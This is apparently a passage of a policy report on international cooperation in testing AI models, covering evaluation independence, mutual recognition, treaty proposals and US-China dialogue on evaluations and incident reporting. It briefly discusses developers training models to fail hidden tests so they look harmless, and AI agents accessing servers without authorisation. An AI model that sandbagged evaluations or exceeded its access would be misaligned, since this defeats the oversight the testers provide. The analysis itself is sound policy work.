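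The exercises did not show that Kenya could repeat the tests alone, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a record doesn't prove it couldn't have run them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)), and Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that runs tests designed by others. The AI Office can make up what it lacks more easily than Kenya can, because it has the computers and can write its own tasks later.

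Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation to judge. Money is clearly part of the difficulty. The paper cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. But free credits from a cloud company wouldn't make evaluators independent if the company could withdraw them after an unwelcome finding.

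A small country might therefore get more from a good bilateral agreement than from a seat in a large group. If Britain lent Kenya computing time for three years, trained its staff to run tests and let it publish whatever it found, Kenya could check models in Kiswahili without waiting for the next joint exercise. But Britain would have to want this, and Kenya would be negotiating from a weaker position with a country that has many other partners.

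### What trade agreements do to outsiders

Economists have long argued about whether deals between a few countries help or hinder agreements among many. Jagdish Bhagwati feared that preferential trade deals, which lower tariffs only for their members, were mostly stumbling blocks rather than building blocks for free trade worldwide. A country with privileged access to a large market has a reason to oppose a wider deal that would give its rivals the same access. Overlapping deals also leave companies with a tangle of rules, which he compared to a bowl of spaghetti.

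Richard Baldwin expected trade deals to gain members. He argued that exporters outside a deal lose business to competitors inside it and press their governments to join. Each new member increases the losses for those still outside, so countries join one after another.

Evidence from trade is mixed on whether preferential agreements help or hinder wider liberalization. Nuno Limão found that in world trade talks, the United States cut its tariffs less on goods it already imported from preferential partners. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found that Latin American countries that lowered tariffs for their free-trade partners tended to lower them for outsiders too.

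Bhagwati's worry applies only weakly to today's AI memoranda. They give no company better access to a market, so Britain loses nothing when Canada signs with South Korea. For the same reason, they put little of the pressure Baldwin describes on other governments to join. But governments may want to keep early access to models to themselves. The United States has more to lose by sharing an unreleased model with ten governments than by sharing a testing protocol with them.

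Agreements that included mutual recognition would affect outsiders more. Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo found that regional agreements on product standards increased trade between members but not necessarily with the rest of the world. When members harmonised their standards, excluded countries' exports could fall, especially to markets that had made their standards stricter. Mutual recognition increased overall trade more, unless it came with restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefit to goods made in member countries.

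Suppose a British AI developer and an Indian one both want to sell in Britain and the United States, and each country requires a test that costs £5 million. If neither government accepts the other's test, each developer pays £10 million. If the two governments accept each other's tests for all models, each developer pays £5 million. If they do so only for models developed in Britain or the United States, the British developer pays £5 million and the Indian one still pays £10 million. The Indian developer's costs haven't risen, but it may now lose customers to its British rival.

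Governments could avoid most of this harm by accepting a test regardless of where the developer is based, and by letting other countries' institutes join once they pass an audit. The agreement could then spread as Baldwin's domino theory predicts. This approach suits tests of finished models better than tests of secret ones, since every new institute adds to the risk of a leak.

### A network, a standard or a treaty

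The Network has the advantage that it already exists and includes the United States, Britain and the EU. Its members can also divide up work that no two of them would finish alone. UK AISI reports that three members presented guidance on separate problems at the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what testers should disclose, and France's about what to test when resources are short. France's institute advises testers to start from the decision that a test should inform and ask which results would change it.

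The Network's main failing is that it cannot require members to do anything, including take part. Most countries are also outside it. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the Network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, stresses that all 193 UN member states established the panel. The link could give excluded countries some influence over what the institutes measure, but it would not give the panel any models to test.

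An international standard would reach further. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, Subcommittee 42, and Lang urges the institutes to bring their testing work to it. The best argument for this route comes from trade law. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A testing method that became an ISO/IEC standard could therefore enter many countries' laws without a separate agreement between each pair, at least for AI sold inside products.

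An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, and tests of AI models change much faster. A standard for particular hacking tasks would be out of date by the time it was published, and publishing the tasks would spoil them as tests. Standards are better suited to practices that change slowly, such as keeping logs, reporting margins of error and checking automated graders against human graders.

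Only a treaty could give an international body the power to stop a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that, unlike the memoranda, would be legally binding. It would apply above a set threshold of computing power used in training. Developers would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

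The difficulty is getting states to agree on enough to sign. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would also need regular changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that just reached a limit of 10²⁴ operations could be matched two years later with a quarter as many, and the new model would escape the rules. Under some of the proposals, states would review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. A treaty that had to be ratified again for each change could not keep up, so states would have to give up more control by letting an expert body set the threshold.

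Recent diplomacy doesn't suggest that the leading states are ready for this. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that France and India persuaded China to sign a joint declaration on AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The most widely supported text available lacked the signatures of the two governments with the most experience of testing frontier models.

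Governments might agree more easily on a body with a narrower job. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body on AI systems that are good at hacking (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). It would set standards for containment (the measures that stop a model from reaching outside systems during development and testing). It would also keep a register of serious incidents, and the register should eventually become public. Governments could agree to this without settling what score makes a model too dangerous to sell, and countries without a developer would learn about failures they now hear about late or never. The body would still need American cooperation, because most of the companies with incidents to report are in the United States.

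## Agreements between rivals: the United States and China

China is not part of the Network or any of the bilateral testing agreements described so far, but its developers are the main rivals of American developers. Even if allies aligned their tests perfectly, they could still worry that strict rules at home would let China get ahead. An agreement between the United States and China would address that worry directly, but the two governments have so far promised little more than to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents.

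### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

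That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept it whatever the other did.

Talks resumed under President Trump. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

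The two governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official descriptions, which are almost identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "in November 2026". Both descriptions give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions testing.

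Bessent added testing to the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation, and the September wording does not commit China to such an exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but admitted that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major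 military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

The summit was separate from the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and were preparing for it in their trade talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither article shows that the dialogue took place or that anyone shared a testing method.

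### Why rivals find evaluations hard to share

Some kinds of technical cooperation are safer between rivals than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, written protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. It examines whether cooperation in each area could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It rates verification and protocols as less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations.

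Their reasoning depends on how much new information each activity produces. Verification checks an existing claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluation might try to find out what the training data was. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because a rival can use shared computers or software to build stronger models.

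An evaluation can uncover abilities that nobody knew about, and tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive security information. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI could do to it, and few governments would share that knowledge with a rival.

Bucknall and colleagues' ranking is a judgement about typical projects, not advice to governments to avoid the harder areas. They think general testing software such as Britain's Inspect probably exposes no secrets. The easier areas also have risks. An inspector who checks the number of chips in a data centre might learn how the building is guarded, and governments may use standard-setting to favour their own companies.

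Private test questions are also harder to share between rivals than between allies, who mainly have to worry about leaks. Rivals have to plan for deliberate misuse as well. If American testers gave a Chinese institute their hidden hacking tasks, a Chinese developer could train its model to solve them, or to fail them so that it looked harmless.

A rival could also understate its results by making little effort to draw out a model's full capabilities, and then plausibly claim that it had just used a simpler prompt.

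This suspicion makes good news from a rival much less useful. Suppose American officials think a new Chinese model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. They think China would always report a safe model as safe, but would also report a dangerous one as safe 30% of the time. If China reports that the model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 23% (0.15/0.65). If an ally would report a dangerous model as safe only 2% of the time, the same report from the ally would lower the chance to about 2%. Bad news is easier to believe, because a government rarely gains by admitting that its country's model is dangerous. However, it might exaggerate a model's hacking skill to impress a rival.

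Better verification could eventually help here. Bucknall and colleagues discuss verifiable audits, which would let others confirm that reported results are accurate. The two sides would still have to agree on how much elicitation to do.

### Who would run the exchange

Bessent leads on US relations with China, but CAISI, the government's institute for testing models, belongs to the Commerce Department, not his Treasury Department. The two departments have disagreed over China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent publicly pointed to Commerce as responsible for not putting a company on a trade blacklist, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a Commerce rule restricting Chinese access to AI chips.

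CAISI would also be an awkward partner for China because one of its tasks is to assess rival countries' AI systems. It worked with Britain to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether its staff had come to compare methods or to gather information.

Several bodies in Beijing also have a stake in the subject. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue alongside his work on trade. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the senior Communist Party official Cai Qi, the foreign minister and the head of the economic planning commission among those who joined Xi in Shenzhen. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public chatbots, and a think tank under the industry ministry has published safety commitments that leading Chinese developers signed.

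China's closest counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes, not a government department. Its members could supply the experts that China's delegation lacked in Geneva, but the association would probably need a ministry's backing to commit the government to a joint test.

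MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts. Only the officials can agree to share a protocol, but they may need the experts to tell them which parts are dangerous to share. The incident channel also needs both, but public statements before the Shenzhen summit did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

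### Four modest forms of cooperation

The two governments could start with exchanges that require less trust than a joint test of an unreleased model.

| Exchange | What it would prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an incident | That both governments consider the same events serious | Very little until one of them reports an incident |
| Published test protocols | How each government says it tests | Only what each chooses to publish |
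| Parallel tests of the same open-weight model | Whether both teams get similar results from the same tasks | How good each team is at elicitation |
| Exchange of methods without results | What each side looks for, and how | Techniques that might help the other side's developers |

A common definition of an AI incident is the most urgent because the two governments have already agreed to set up a channel that depends on it. Experts disagree about what it should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese university's server, read some files and left,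 Washington would have to report it under Triolo's version, but perhaps not under Chan's.

Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other. A common definition would make a failure to report easier to recognise if the incident later came to light, but even with these rules it would not prove that either side was reporting everything.

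The United States would give up very little by publishing protocols, since NIST's draft guidance and the Network's document are already public. China could publish equivalent documents, and each side could point out where the other's advice was vague or unsound. Neither could tell from a document whether the other's testers followed it. Terrorists and criminals could also read anything published for the rival government, so the protocols would have to leave out dangerous details.

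Parallel tests of an open-weight model would provide better evidence. Both teams could download the same files without asking permission, and each could rerun the other's test. If the Chinese team reported that the model solved 10 of 100 public hacking tasks and the American team found that it solved 40, they could compare logs to find the cause of the difference, as the three institutes did in the 2024 pilot.

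Such a test would not show that either side was honest about its unreleased models, because both would know that the other could check this result. Each team might also hold back its best techniques for eliciting a model's abilities to avoid teaching them to a rival. The scores would then agree, but both would be too low. Using easy public tasks would reduce the temptation to hold back but make the test less relevant to dangerous abilities.

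The choice of which model to test could also cause trouble. Most Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict them as a covert attempt to hold back its AI industry. A joint finding that a Chinese open model was dangerous could lead to that accusation. The teams could reduce this risk by testing one American and one Chinese model.

Exchanging methods without results comes closest to what Bessent proposed in November. MacCarthy and Schonander favour it too, and want each side to describe how it tests and reduces a few specific risks, without making its own safety measures depend on the other's. Neither government would have to disclose an embarrassing score, but without results neither could tell whether the other's methods work. The sensitivity of the exchange would also depend heavily on the subject. Advice on getting a model to explain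 how to make a pathogen is dangerous to share, unlike advice on checking an automated grader against human markers.

Some experts want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas premature while trust is so low. Their more cautious approach is easier to start, but neither country gives anything up, so each has as strong an incentive to race as before.

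### Whether any exchange helps a competitor

Critics can object that even a modest exchange strengthens a competitor. With better tests, a developer can find faults sooner and sell a more reliable model. Elicitation techniques can also improve a model's performance in ordinary use. Bessent himself argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

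A country can gain from making its rival's technology safer. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. The United States would similarly benefit if a Chinese developer learned to stop its AI agents from hacking American hospitals.

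This argument justifies an exchange only if the added safety is worth more than the lost advantage. Suppose an exchange lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the United States $100 billion from 3% to 2%. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year to the United States, even if China gains as much. But if the exchange also taught Chinese developers techniques that cost American companies $5 billion a year in lost business, the United States would lose more than it gained. Guidance on keeping logs or reporting incidents should pass this test easily, especially where it is already public. The critics have a much stronger case against sharing advanced methods for drawing out a model's hacking or biological skills.

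Researchers in the two countries also share much knowledge without a bilateral agreement. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. An official exchange of basic methods would probably add little to what Chinese developers can already learn from published research.

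Supporting an exchange doesn't require a softer policy on chips. McGuire wants tighter export controls, which he says would not rule out cooperation on AI safety, and he wants to keep those controls out of the dialogue. In practice the two subjects are hard to separate, because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The technology deal between Britain and the United States stalled over much smaller disputes.
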